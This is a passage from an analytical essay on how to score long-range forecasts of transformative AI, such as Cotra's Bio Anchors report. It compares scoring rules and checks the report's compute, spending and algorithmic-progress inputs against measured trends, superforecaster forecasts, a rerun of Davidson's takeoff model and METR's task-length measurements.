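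Under the CRPS, the ranking flips in 2047, nine years later than under the log score. The log score depends only on the probability a forecaster gave to the year TAI arrives, while under the CRPS probability on nearby years also counts toward the score. The rival put a lot of probability on the early 2030s, which helps it under the CRPS if TAI arrives in 2042 but not under the log score. Both rules are proper, so for an arrival between 2038 and 2046, a judge who waits could choose whichever rule favors a preferred forecaster. The judge should pick the rule in advance and write it on the record card.

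The example also depends on the shape of the rival's curve. Suppose a second, more confident rival has a bell curve centred on the end of 2030 with a standard deviation of three years, which puts about two-thirds of its probability between the end of 2027 and the end of 2033. Only 9% of its probability falls before the end of 2026, so the ratio in favour of Bio Anchors at that point is just 1.06.

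The confident rival gave 13 times as much probability as Bio Anchors to TAI arriving in 2030, but less to every year from 2037 on, and about one in nine billion to 2050. It would therefore score very badly if TAI arrived in 2050. Avati and colleagues dislike such harsh treatment of confident mistakes, but here it seems fair, since the forecaster had all but ruled out that year.

A judge who doesn't want to wait for the event could calculate the score the older forecast would get for each possible arrival year, then average those scores, weighted by a newer forecast's probabilities for those years. The average would be only as reliable as the newer forecast.

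### How little the early years can show

A wide distribution risks very little at the start. Bio Anchors gave a probability of 0.96 to TAI not arriving by the end of 2026, so even a forecaster who was certain that TAI would never come would lead it then by a factor of only 1/0.96, or 1.04. If TAI still hasn't arrived, the largest possible lead will be 1.09 at the end of 2030 and 1.22 at the end of 2036. Waiting can therefore do almost nothing to discredit Bio Anchors for being too early.

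Early years without TAI also favour the forecasters who thought it least likely to arrive in those years, so forecasts with the latest arrival dates lead at first. That lead is provisional, because a forecaster who gave TAI almost no probability of arriving in the next decade will lose far more if it does.

A likelihood ratio of 3 is usually considered modest evidence and a ratio of 10 strong evidence. If the longer forecast gave almost no probability to the years that have passed without the event, the ratio in its favor reaches 3 when those years held about two-thirds of the shorter forecast's probability, and 10 when they held nine-tenths. The more probability the longer forecast also gave to those years, the longer it takes to reach either ratio.

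| Comparison, if TAI hasn't arrived | Ratio at the end of 2026 | Ratio reaches 3 | Ratio reaches 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bio Anchors over the steady rival | 1.46 | 2041 | 2066 |
| Bio Anchors over the confident rival | 1.06 | 2032 | 2035 |
| Davidson's semi-informative priors over Bio Anchors | 1.00 | about 2092 | not by 2100 |

It takes 21 years without TAI to reach a ratio of 3 in favor of Bio Anchors over the steady rival, and 46 years to reach a ratio of 10. Against the confident rival, the same ratios take 12 and 15 years. A confident forecast is much easier to test, even though the confident rival currently looks better than the steady one.

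The last row uses Epoch AI's figures for Davidson's report: 6% by 2030, 11% by 2050 and 20% by 2100. Davidson and Cotra disagreed by a factor of four about the whole century, but their probabilities for the 2020s were so similar that six years without TAI give no evidence about which of them was closer. If TAI hasn't arrived by 2050, the likelihood ratio in Davidson's favor will still be only 1.7.

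The range Cotra thought defensible, a 2% to 45% chance of TAI by 2036, is also hard to narrow by waiting. Ten more years without TAI would favour the low end over the high end by a factor of 0.98/0.55, or about 1.8.

These ratios are valid only if the forecasts began on the same day. If one is newer, the judge should compare them only over the years since it came out. This requires dividing the older forecast's probability of no TAI through today by its probability of no TAI through the newer forecast's release date. For example, according to Epoch AI, Cotra's 2022 revision reaches a 10% probability of TAI in 2026. Counting from the end of 2022, the original forecast gives the four years without TAI a probability of 0.96/0.988, or 0.97, and the revision gives them 0.90, a ratio of 1.08 in favor of the original. Without this correction, the judge would also penalize the older forecast for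 years whose outcome the newer forecaster already knew.

### Why one event can't show calibration

Checking how often it rained on days when a weather forecaster gave a 30% chance of rain helps show whether she is calibrated. With a single event, the frequency can only be 0% or 100%, so any forecaster who was uncertain will look miscalibrated. If TAI hasn't come by 2036, the frequency will be 0%, compared with Cotra's forecast of 18% and Davidson's of 8%, but that won't mean either forecaster made a mistake.

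Splitting the period into years or months gives more forecasts to score but no more evidence. The steady rival gave every year a 6.7% chance, which implies 0.4 expected arrivals over six years, and there have been none. Each year without the event scores ln 0.933, and the six scores add up to −0.416, which is exactly the censored log score from before.

The years aren't independent tests either. If TAI needs 10^37 FLOP, it was not going to arrive in the 2020s, so the six misses have a single cause.

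A proper score doesn't solve this, because it rewards honest forecasting only on average. If the steady rival's curve were exactly right, TAI would still fail to arrive by the end of 2026 about two times in three, and Bio Anchors would score better each time. Statisticians normally average over many cases. Zobolas and colleagues recommend at least 50 to 100 for comparing survival models, and one of Yanagisawa's test datasets has 7,874 records, about 70% of them censored. TAI provides only one record, which is censored. A judge would need many other forecasts by Cotra with known outcomes to tell whether she is well calibrated.

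### Why distance from the median is the wrong score

Many people judge a timeline by how many years its median was off. Astral Codex Ten calls the conclusion of Bio Anchors "twenty years too late", but transformative AI hasn't arrived, so that error can only be measured against other people's current forecasts.

Scoring a forecast by the distance between its median and the actual date would be a poor method even if the date were known. Averaged over many forecasts, this distance is a proper score only for the median, so forecasters who want a good score will state their medians honestly. But they can say anything about the rest of the distribution without changing their score, including the chance of TAI in the next ten years, which Open Philanthropy most wanted to know.

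Scoring a forecast by the distance from its median also treats early and late misses as equal, even when the forecaster gave them different probabilities. Bio Anchors has a median of 2052 and a long tail on the late side, so its yearly probability is higher before the median than long after it. Arrival in either 2035 or 2069 would be 17 years from the median, but Bio Anchors gave 1.6% to 2035 and 0.6% to 2069, so the later date should count against it more.

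If forecasts are scored by their distance from the year TAI arrives, both rivals, at 2030, would tie with Bio Anchors, at 2052, if it arrived in 2041. Under the log score, the advantage would shift to Bio Anchors at an arrival year of 2038 against the steady rival and 2037 against the confident one. If TAI arrived in 2040, the confident rival would win on distance because it would be ten years off and Bio Anchors twelve, even though it had given 2040 less than a tenth of the probability that Bio Anchors did.

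Davidson's report gives only a 20% chance of the event by 2100, so it has no median before then. A judge can't score it by distance from the median, but can easily calculate its censored log score, which is about −0.04 at the end of 2026.

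## Comparing the forecast inputs with what happened

Six years without TAI are weak evidence about Bio Anchors, but Cotra built its arrival distribution from smaller forecasts that we can already check. She predicted how fast compute would get cheaper, how much a developer would spend on the largest training run, and how quickly better algorithms would reduce the compute a given model needs. Researchers measure all three, but it is harder to work out how much an error in one of them should change the predicted arrival date.

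### What Cotra assumed and what Epoch AI measured

From 2020 to 2025, Cotra expected spending on the most expensive training run to double about every six months, from roughly $1 million to $1 billion. After that, she expected it to double every two years until it reached the 1% ceiling. She expected the price of compute to halve every two and a half years throughout.

She forecast that algorithmic progress would halve the compute requirement every two years for the medium-horizon, long-horizon and evolution anchors, every three years for the short-horizon and genome anchors, and every three and a half years for the lifetime anchor. She reasoned that if a transformative model needed as little compute as the lifetime anchor implies, researchers would have less room to reduce it further. For the same reason, she capped the total reduction at a factor ranging from 100 for the lifetime and short-horizon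 anchors to 100,000 for the evolution anchor.

The table gives each rate as a yearly factor, with orders of magnitude (factors of ten) a year in brackets. A quantity that doubles every T years grows by a factor of 2^(1/T) a year, or 0.301/T orders of magnitude. The orders of magnitude for price, spending and algorithms add up to the growth in effective compute.

| Input | Cotra, 2020 to 2025 | Cotra, after 2025 | Epoch AI's measured trend |
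|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 1.3x (0.12) | 1.3x (0.12) | 1.35x to 1.6x (0.13 to 0.20) |
| Spending on the largest run | 4x (0.60) | 1.4x (0.15) | 2.6x (0.41) |
| Training compute of the largest run | 5.3x (0.72) | 1.9x (0.27) | 3.5x to 4.6x (0.54 to 0.66) |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.2x to 1.4x (0.09 to 0.15) | 1.2x to 1.4x (0.09 to 0.15) | 3x (0.48) |
| Effective compute | 6.4x to 7.5x (0.81 to 0.87) | 2.3x to 2.6x (0.36 to 0.42) | 10.5x to 14x (1.02 to 1.14) |

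The last column uses rates that Epoch AI had published by 2025, and Astral Codex Ten relied on nearly the same ones in 2026. Epoch AI directly estimates that training compute grows 4.6x a year. Multiplying its figures for spending and price gives only 3.5x, partly because the price trend depends on the years measured. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) cites the Epoch AI trend as 4.5x but forecasts about 3.5x from then on, partly because most companies had not kept any model in service that used much more training compute than GPT-4.

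Cotra expected training compute to grow slightly faster before 2025 than it did, with growth slowing sharply afterward. Most of the measured trend comes from before 2025, so it is a fair test of her forecast for that period but only early evidence about the later one. She used the same rate of algorithmic progress for both periods, and that rate is too low for both.

Her forecast for the size of the largest run in 2025 was very close. She expected a $1 billion run at 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar, or 4 × 10^26 FLOP in total. GPT-4, released in March 2023, took roughly 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and two years of growth at 4.5x per year would bring that to about 6 × 10^26. Redwood Research places Grok 3, which xAI released in early 2025, on that trend.

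This result came from two errors that cancelled out. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, cost about $400 million to train, well under $1 billion. Compute was also cheaper than Cotra had assumed, and in 2022 she raised her figure for 2025 from 4 × 10^17 to 3.8 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar. She gave three reasons, which Hadshar quotes in a comparison of Cotra's inputs with other forecasts. The chip she had used as a reference was about to be replaced by one that was two to three times better per dollar, big companies paid a half to a third of the rental price she had used, and developers were getting about half of a chip's theoretical speed instead of a third. Together these multiply FLOP per dollar by between 6 and 13.5, which corrects her starting point but barely changes the rate at which she expected compute to get cheaper.

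### The cost of one run and the cost of the build-out

Scott Alexander writes on Astral Codex Ten that Cotra and Davidson "more or less predicted the giant data center buildout". He defines the input as the money companies are willing to spend on AI chips and data centres, but Cotra's input was the cost of compute for one final training run.

OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, so a $400 million run for GPT-4.5 would be about 6% of that. The rest went to experiments, other models and serving customers. Cotra's $1 billion was two and a half times too high as a forecast of one run, but at least seven times too low as a forecast of a leading company's whole compute budget.

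A headline about a $10 billion data centre doesn't mean that anyone has paid for a $10 billion training run, because the owner uses the data centre for years. Suppose a company expects the data centre to last four years and spends three months training a single model on all of it. The run uses a sixteenth of the data centre's life, so it costs about $625 million plus electricity.

The two quantities also grow at different rates. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* (2026) puts growth in compute capacity at 2.6x in a year, compared with the 4.5x trend for the largest runs.

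Cotra deserves credit for her reasoning about money, which was an unusual way to forecast AI spending in 2020, when the largest training runs cost a few million dollars. She noted that Microsoft and Alphabet each held more than $100 billion in cash at the end of 2019, and that a large company could probably borrow 10% to 50% of its market value for such a lucrative project. She guessed from this that a company could spend hundreds of billions of dollars on a transformative project by 2040. About $100 billion of that would go on the final training run, because salaries, data and smaller experiments would bring the total to two to ten times the cost of the run itself. Her ceiling of 1% of national output drew on the Manhattan Project, which cost about 1.7% of one year's output spread over five years, and the Apollo programme, which cost about 3.6% spread over its four peak years.

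### What the superforecasters expected

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). Between June and October, 80 superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests) and 89 subject experts made forecasts. Three of the questions resemble inputs to Cotra's model, and Hadshar converted the superforecasters' answers into that model's units in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*.

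The ranges below run from the superforecasters' most conservative answers to their most aggressive, and Hadshar treats them as 90% intervals. The measured halving and doubling times come from converting the yearly factors in the last table back into years.

| Input | Cotra | XPT superforecasters, median | XPT range | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 4 × 10^17 for 2025; 3.8 × 10^18 in her 2022 revision | 7 × 10^17 for 2024 | 3.6 × 10^17 to 1.5 × 10^18 | Above the XPT range by 2023 |
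| Price halves every | 2.5 years | 4.1 years | 2.6 to 7.5 years | 1.5 to 2.3 years |
| Most expensive run | $1 billion for 2025 | $35 million for 2024 | $10 million to $70 million | About $400 million (GPT-4.5) |
| Spending doubles every | 2 to 2.5 years after 2025 | 8.4 years | 6.7 to 11.2 years | 0.7 years |
| Compute requirement halves every | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years | 1.5 to 3.4 years | 0.6 years |

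The comparison is rough because the questions differ. Tournament forecasters predicted the retail price of a chip, while Cotra meant the price a large company pays. They also predicted efficiency at classifying images, which is narrower than efficiency at training a transformative model. Still, the superforecasters did much worse than Cotra on spending, despite answering two years later and about an earlier date.

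The tournament forecasters' medians for 2024 imply a largest run of $35 million × 7 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar, or about 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. GPT-4 passed that by March 2023, less than five months after the tournament closed. Epoch AI's *Projecting compute trends*, which allowed for a return to slower growth, gave a median of about 8 × 10^25 FLOP for 2025, with an upper bound of 1.4 × 10^26. Cotra's 4 × 10^26 was much closer to the 6 × 10^26 that the trend implies.

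The superforecasters' written reasons help explain the gap. Many started from the cost of recent projects and applied a modest multiplier. One team noted that training costs had been stuck at around $10 million for several years, and another thought that a shortage of text would keep GPT-4 from being much larger than existing models. One team admitted that five of its eight forecasters had used faulty price data, mostly from an outdated Wikipedia article. Cotra started instead from what companies could afford if the potential payoff were large enough, and this method came closer to what happened.

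The superforecasters' inputs produce much later dates than Cotra's. Hadshar put their medians into Cotra's model, kept her compute requirements, and got a 20% chance that the compute for TAI would be affordable by 2050, compared with 46% from Cotra's inputs. The median date moved to about 2090. Even with their most aggressive answers, it was about 2065. Their forecast of slow growth in spending accounted for more of the difference than any other input.

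When the tournament asked the superforecasters about TAI directly, their median probability was 3.75% by 2070. Cotra's model gave about 35% with their own inputs, so most of them must also have doubted the model or its requirements.

### Algorithmic progress, from 3x to 60x a year

Cotra relied mainly on a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown. They retrained six open-source image classifiers from 2012 to 2019 on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and counted the FLOP each needed to match AlexNet, the leading classifier of 2012. The 2019 model needed about 44 times fewer than AlexNet had, so the requirement halved about every 16 months, a 1.7x improvement each year. Hernandez and Brown also found that commercial software for solving optimisation problems had halved its running time at a similar pace, about every 13 months over 21 years. An older survey by Katja Grace covered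 six fields, and a colleague of Cotra's read it as showing halving times of 13 to 36 months.

Cotra then lowered these rates. She argued that researchers could not aim directly at a transformative model, as they could at a well-defined benchmark, because no such model existed yet. It might also need progress on several separate problems at once, such as vision, language and motor control. She wrote, "I have done very little research into algorithmic progress trends," and expected many readers to change the numbers.

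Her adjustment explains only part of the miss. She used 1.4x a year for the medium-horizon anchor. The unadjusted ImageNet result would have given 1.7x, still far below 3x. Measured in orders of magnitude, her adjustment accounts for about a quarter of the gap for that anchor and about a third for the lifetime anchor. The rest comes from the ImageNet result itself. Astral Codex Ten's explanation is that matching AlexNet was an easy task on which researchers had already found the simple savings, and that measured progress can differ by a factor of ten between easy and hard tasks.

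Estimates of algorithmic progress in language models vary widely. Epoch AI's is about 3× a year. The highest is in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. For each level on a capability index, the paper finds the models that reached it with less training compute than any before them, and fits a line to the decline. The weighted average across levels is 1.76 orders of magnitude a year, so the compute needed to reach a given level halves about every two months.

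This measures catching up. Once one company has reached a capability level, others can study what it did, train on text its model produced, and skip its failed experiments. Newer models may also use more of their compute after training. Commenters on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* point out that reasoning models spend much of their compute while answering, so training compute alone no longer tracks the total compute needed to reach a given result.

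Holding the amount of compute fixed pushes the estimate the other way. Some algorithms help only at large scale, so the estimate depends on the scale at which one measures progress. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* calculates that efficiency at 10^18 FLOP doubled about every 13 months, compared with every 8 months in a 2024 estimate. Nearly all of the progress at 10^18 FLOP came from switching from an older kind of language network to the transformer, the design behind current language models.

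Counting individual innovations also gives modest totals. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives rough guesses of the gains: a factor of about 3 for mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each piece of text, less than 1.5 for five other common design changes combined, and perhaps 2 for tricks that an earlier study missed. The product is at most 9, or two years' progress at 3x a year. Any further progress at that rate would need other sources, such as the methods that let models handle much longer texts.

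| Estimate | What it measures | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | Future fall in the compute needed for a transformative model | 1.2x to 1.4x |
| Hernandez and Brown, 2020 | Compute to match the best image classifier of 2012 | 1.7x |
| Forethought | Language-model efficiency at a fixed 10^18 FLOP | About 1.9x |
| Epoch AI, 2022, as cited by Hadshar | Past fall in compute requirements | 2.5x |
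| Epoch AI, 2025 | Training efficiency of language models | About 3x |
| MIRI | Compute to reach a level that some model has already reached | About 60x |

Cotra's input was the compute that the first developer to train a transformative model would need in a given year. The 60x figure instead measures catching up to an existing result, which doesn't apply to the first developer. The ImageNet figure also measures catch-up, since the later models were matching a result from 2012. Her source therefore measured a different quantity from the one she needed, and in a different field.

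The closest match is Epoch AI's 3x estimate, which covers large language models near the frontier. It is still a proxy, because language models might improve faster than whatever kind of model turns out to be transformative.

The 60x figure also fits badly with the rest of her model. If the effective compute of the largest run had grown by 1.76 orders of magnitude a year since 2020, it would have passed 10^38 FLOP by October 2026, more than the central requirement of every anchor except evolution. Since TAI hasn't arrived, anyone who puts 60x into Bio Anchors has to conclude that most of the anchors were far too low.

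### John Crox's rerun of the takeoff model

In 2023 Davidson published a model of AI takeoff, the period in which AI goes from doing a small share of economic work to doing nearly all of it. It extends Cotra's method by letting AI systems speed up AI research as they take over more of its tasks. Under the model's standard settings, AI becomes able to automate the whole economy in about 2040. According to Astral Codex Ten, which reports a slightly different output, Davidson's additions moved the median for AGI from 2053 to 2043.

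John Crox reran the model in 2025 with two changes. First, he replaced Davidson's growth rate for effective compute, about 2.5x a year, with Epoch AI's measured trends, which come to about 12x, including 3x from algorithms. Davidson's model derives software progress from the growth in research staff and computing, and each doubling of those inputs yields 1.25 doublings of efficiency. To get 3x a year, Crox raised the inputs' growth from 18% to 140% a year, which gives 2.4^1.25, or about 3. This change alone moved full automation from 2040 to late 2034.

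Crox also changed how much compute full automation requires. Davidson had assumed 10^36 FLOP with the algorithms of 2022. Crox started from AI systems of late 2024, whose effective training compute he put at about 10^27 FLOP, and judged that they could automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. Davidson had assumed that going from 1% to 100% takes six orders of magnitude more compute, so going from 2.5% to 100% takes a little over five. That puts the requirement at 2 × 10^32 FLOP, 5,000 times lower than Davidson's.

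| Version of the takeoff model | Full automation |
|---|---|
| Davidson's settings | 2040 |
| Measured growth rates only | Late 2034 |
| Lower requirement only | 2032 |
| Both changes | Late 2028 |
| Crox's average across his scenarios | 2030 |

Crox also let growth slow in his central and conservative scenarios, since the largest data centres would otherwise soon cost hundreds of billions of dollars. His aggressive scenario has no slowdown. The dates range from 2026 in the aggressive scenario to 2035 in the conservative one.

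The growth rates are measurements, but the 2.5% is a judgement, which Crox called "hard to ground empirically". He thought anything from 1% to 10% was reasonable, and warned that 0.25% or 15% would move the dates substantially. In his conservative scenario, 2024 systems can automate 1% of research tasks, and the distance from there to 100% is eight orders of magnitude instead of six. The requirement is then 10^35 FLOP, only ten times lower than Davidson's.

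Astral Codex Ten says that when Crox recalculates the model "with Epoch's numbers", it estimates AGI in 2030. By Crox's own account, those numbers move the estimate only to late 2034. The rest of the shift comes from his estimate of what current systems can do, which a judge can't count as a failed prediction by Davidson.

### Does one parameter explain the error?

Alexander thinks Cotra got most inputs about right but "got killed on algorithmic progress", and that correcting this one parameter would have brought her forecast very close to current ones. As evidence, he says that Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6x a year, but it grew 10.7x.

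Crox's factors for the same two quantities are 2.5x and about 12x. Alexander and Crox both get their measured factor by multiplying 3x for algorithms by a figure for training compute. Their results differ by 0.05 orders of magnitude a year because Alexander uses 3.6x for compute and Crox uses about 4x.

The expected factors are further apart. Alexander puts expected algorithmic progress at 1.3x, which leaves 2.8x for training compute, between the 5.3x Cotra assumed up to 2025 and the 1.9x she assumed afterwards. Crox's 2.5x is for Davidson's slower settings, where training compute grows about 1.9x a year.

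Dividing the distance to AGI by the yearly growth rate shows that 2.5x a year fits Cotra's forecast better than 3.6x. Alexander describes the distance from the models of 2020 as about twelve orders of magnitude. At 3.6x a year, or 0.56 orders of magnitude, that takes 22 years and gives 2042. At 2.5x it takes 30 years and gives 2050, close to her actual median of 2052. Raising only algorithmic progress from 1.3x to 3x increases the 2.5x rate to 5.8x and gives 2036. Correcting training compute as well gives 10.7x and 2032. By this arithmetic, the algorithmic input explains about 14 of the 18 years between 2050 and 2032.

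The division leaves out Cotra's ceilings on algorithmic progress, which matter a great deal. The next table shows a hand rerun of Bio Anchors for the central requirement of each anchor. The rerun starts from her 2025 values of $1 billion in spending and 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar, and counts algorithmic progress from 2020 at her rate for each anchor. It caps spending at 1% of US output, which is about $240 billion in 2025 and grows 3% a year. Each date is the year a developer could afford the training run.

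| Anchor | Cotra's inputs | Algorithms 3x a year, her ceilings kept | Algorithms 3x a year, no ceilings | As before, with training compute also at its measured rate (3.5x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 2028 | Before 2025 | Before 2025 | Before 2025 |
| Short horizon | 2038 | 2038 | 2029 | 2028 |
| Genome | 2041 | 2038 | 2030 | 2029 |
| Medium horizon | 2044 | 2044 | 2032 | 2030 |
| Long horizon | 2055 | 2055 | 2036 | 2034 |
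| Evolution | 2078 | 2078 | 2041 | 2041 |

With Cotra's weights, the anchors that need less compute than the medium-horizon anchor add up to 35%, and the medium-horizon anchor brings the total to 65%. The median therefore falls within that anchor, so its row is used for the median. With her inputs, the hand calculation gives 2044 and her model gives 2052, because the hand calculation replaces each anchor's wide range of compute requirements with one central value. The columns are therefore useful for comparison with each other, but not with her published dates.

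The medium-horizon requirement is 3 × 10^34 FLOP, and Cotra let algorithmic progress reduce it by a factor of at most 1,000. Progress reaches that limit in 2040 at her rate and in 2026 at 3x a year. Either way, a developer still has to buy 3 × 10^31 FLOP, which costs about $400 billion and becomes affordable only in 2044. So if a judge corrects the speed of algorithmic progress but keeps the limit, the median doesn't change.

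Removing the ceilings on algorithmic progress brings the forecast forward twelve years, to 2032. Correcting training compute as well moves it only two more years, to 2030. So Alexander is right that algorithmic progress accounts for most of the error, provided the correction covers both its speed and its ceiling. Measured progress already casts doubt on the ceilings. At 3x a year since mid-2020, efficiency had improved about 1,000-fold by October 2026, which is ten times the limit Cotra set for the lifetime and short-horizon anchors and equal to the limit for the medium-horizon anchor.

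The 2032 date also assumes that algorithms keep improving at 3x a year until then. If they improve at that rate through 2026 and then slow to Cotra's rate, with no ceiling, the medium-horizon date is about 2037. About seven of the twelve years therefore come from progress that researchers have already measured, and five from a trend that may not last.

The same method agrees with Crox's partial result. Davidson's requirement of 10^36 FLOP with 2022 algorithms is equivalent to about 9 × 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, which becomes affordable in 2034 at the rates in the last column. Neither calculation makes a requirement that large affordable by 2030.

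Faster growth also makes the choice of anchor less important, as Alexander argues. A requirement ten times larger delays the date by about two and a half years at Cotra's rates after 2025, but by one year at the measured rates, at least until spending reaches its ceiling. Faster growth doesn't show that the requirement itself is right, though, and nothing in the input table tests it.

### Inputs without ranges

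Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, predicted faster algorithmic progress than Cotra had assumed, though he had two more years of data than she did. He also thought her model was overconfident because it treated the halving times for price and algorithms as "static singular values". *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* had made a similar objection.

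This affects scoring as well as the width of the curve. A proper scoring rule needs the probability a forecaster gave to what happened, which a single value doesn't provide. Cotra's rate for algorithmic progress is around 0.12 orders of magnitude a year, and the measured rate is 0.48. Suppose her real belief was a bell curve centred on 0.12. If its standard deviation was 0.05, she gave a rate of at least 0.48 a probability below one in a trillion, and the miss is a severe error. If it was 0.2, she gave it almost 4%, and the miss is an ordinary surprise. Her written caveats suggest that the wider curve is closer to what she believed, but a judge can't derive a probability from them.

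As a result, her arrival distribution was too narrow. If she had given equal chances to her own rate of algorithmic progress and to 3x a year without a ceiling, the medium-horizon anchor in the hand calculation would have put half its weight on 2032 and half on 2044. The curve would then have given much more probability to the 2030s without any change to the anchors. Alexander thinks a formal test with ranges like these would have shown how much the forecast depended on algorithmic progress.

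The superforecasters gave ranges, so a judge can score them. Their 90% interval for FLOP per dollar missed by 2023, and their interval for the most expensive training run, $10 million to $70 million by the end of 2024, missed if GPT-4.5 counts as a 2024 run. If a forecaster is well calibrated, two independent 90% intervals will both miss about 1% of the time. These two aren't fully independent, since anyone who underestimated the AI boom would tend to get both wrong, but the result still suggests that the intervals were too narrow. Cotra's estimates were closer on spending, but they were single values, so a judge can't tell how confident she was in them.

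## Checking benchmark and task-length milestones

Besides the compute, money and algorithms that go into AI, a judge can check whether AI systems passed particular tests, or finished tasks of a particular length, when the forecasters expected them to. This only works if the forecasters named the tests and the years beforehand.

### The reports named tasks but not years

None of the six headline results from 2020 and 2021 is a forecast that AI will do a specific task by a specific year. Davidson's semi-informative priors could hardly produce such a forecast, because he set aside what AI systems can do.

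Cotra (2020) came closest in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, which lists work that she thought neural networks could do largely or entirely after training on problems with quick feedback. The list, which gives no years, includes customer service, telemarketing, booking appointments, copy-editing, finding citations, routine coding, and factory jobs such as tying knots and glueing. She thought such models could automate, or make much more efficient, over 5% of the economically valuable work that people did in 2020. She also sketched how to build a customer-service model by starting with a language model trained on internet text and then tuning it on transcripts of real calls.

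Coding assistants have since become common, which fits the list, but arriving in 2040 would have fitted it just as well. Open Philanthropy had the same problem with other people's old long-range forecasts, which it found were often imprecise and therefore difficult to assess.

Without years for the milestones, a judge has to make up Cotra's probability for each one after seeing how it turned out. Suppose two judges estimate the probability Bio Anchors implied for AI finishing eight-hour programming tasks by early 2026. One guesses 5% and the other 40%, which gives her log scores of −3.0 and −0.9. The difference between these scores is more than five times the lead that Bio Anchors has over the steady rival after six years without TAI.

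A judge can sometimes work backwards from a forecast date to milestones that the forecaster never set. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* does this for Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI", matching Nobel Prize winners in most fields, in late 2026 or early 2027. The Redwood author assumed it would arrive in March 2027, took the order of events from AI 2027, a published scenario of very fast progress, and shortened that scenario's timetable to 60% of its length.

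| By | What AI systems at the company should be able to do |
|---|---|
| March 2026 | Usually finish engineering tasks that take a person a day |
| June 2026 | Usually finish tasks that take two weeks |
| September 2026 | Usually finish tasks that take many months |
| December 2026 | Do all, or virtually all, research engineering |
| February 2027 | Do all, or virtually all, AI research and development |

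The author gave Anthropic's date a probability of about 6%. He wanted milestones that Anthropic expected and he did not, since only those could settle anything early. Anthropic's own figures don't correspond exactly to his milestones. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it said Claude was leading 26% of its AI research work in August, up from under 1% in February. That is far from all of it, but the share is rising fast enough that the milestone in the last row hasn't clearly been missed yet.

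Nobody can check Bio Anchors this way without adding a good deal to it. The model covers only what developers can afford, not what AI can do in the years before TAI.

### Cotra's horizons and METR's

Bio Anchors does have one quantity that looks like a milestone, the effective horizon length (the wait for feedback) that separates its short, medium and long anchors. The boundaries of 17 minutes, 12 days and 32 years are a thousand, a million and a billion seconds. Cotra called this length her biggest source of uncertainty, and thought anything from one second to several years was plausible. It matters so much because she multiplied by it:

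training FLOP = F × H × KP^α

F is the FLOP the model uses per second, H is the horizon in seconds, and KP^α is the number of rounds of feedback that a model with P parameters needs. A horizon ten times as long needs ten times the compute.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, publishes a measure that seems to be on the same scale as Cotra's anchors, and the table shows the two side by side. METR gives AI systems software tasks and finds or estimates how long each task takes a skilled person. A system's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The first three METR values come from *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) and predate a correction that lowered recent values by up to 20%. The last comes from *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026).

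| Anchor | Cotra's horizon | In hours | METR's 50% time horizons in that range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 second to 17 minutes | Up to 0.28 | GPT-4 (2023), 3.5 minutes |
| Medium | 17 minutes to 12 days | 0.28 to 278 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 1 hour; GPT-5, 3.6 hours; Claude Opus 4.6, about 12 hours; Claude Mythos Preview, at least 16 hours |
| Long | 12 days to 32 years | 278 to 278,000 | None |

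The two columns measure different things, so they don't show that AI has passed the short-horizon anchor and is more than halfway through the medium one, counting in factors of ten. Epoch AI defines Cotra's horizon by how much data it takes to tell whether a change to the system made it better or worse, so it describes training. METR's horizon describes what the finished system can do. A system that gets feedback at short intervals during training may still be able to complete long tasks.

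Readers of the draft disagreed about what "horizon" meant. One thought it had to mean task length, because otherwise nothing in the model would make a human-level personal assistant arrive later than a human-level summariser. Another replied that a training process could include many tasks lasting days and still have a short average horizon.

Time horizons still provide indirect evidence about the anchors. At the growth rates in the last section, the largest training runs of early 2026 used the equivalent of about 10^30 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. That is between a hundredth and a tenth of the short-horizon requirement, which is about 10^31 FLOP according to Cotra and 10^32 according to Epoch AI, and less than a ten-thousandth of the medium-horizon requirement. Yet systems from this period finish half of the software tasks that take a person 12 hours or more. This is partly because Cotra's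 requirements are for a model that could transform the economy, which no current system can do.

Another part probably comes from feedback that arrives long before the task ends. According to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, an AI system can write its own tests for a software project and revise its work until it passes them. The author tentatively put the 50% time horizon for such projects, when they need no new ideas, at between a month and several years as of 1 March 2026. In Cotra's terms, such a project lasts months but has a horizon of minutes. She had half expected this. In her customer-service example, the horizon is shorter than the call because the right reply to a customer rarely depends on how the conversation will end.

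A judge who accepts this explanation has a reason to move some weight from the longer anchors to the short one. Moving all of it would put 65% on the short-horizon anchor and, with Cotra's other inputs unchanged, shift the median in the hand calculation from 2044 to 2038. That would be too much, because the same Redwood author finds that AI systems have poor judgment on work that is hard to check, which is common in science and business, and that their judgment improves more slowly than their other skills.

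METR's figure also depends heavily on the choice of tasks. Redwood Research estimates that the horizon is about 20 times longer on easily checked projects than on METR's own tasks, and two or three times shorter on engineering tasks picked at random inside AI companies. By these estimates, a system with a 12-hour horizon on METR's tasks could have a horizon of about 240 hours on easily checked projects, which is close to the top of the medium range, and 4 to 6 hours on the random engineering tasks.

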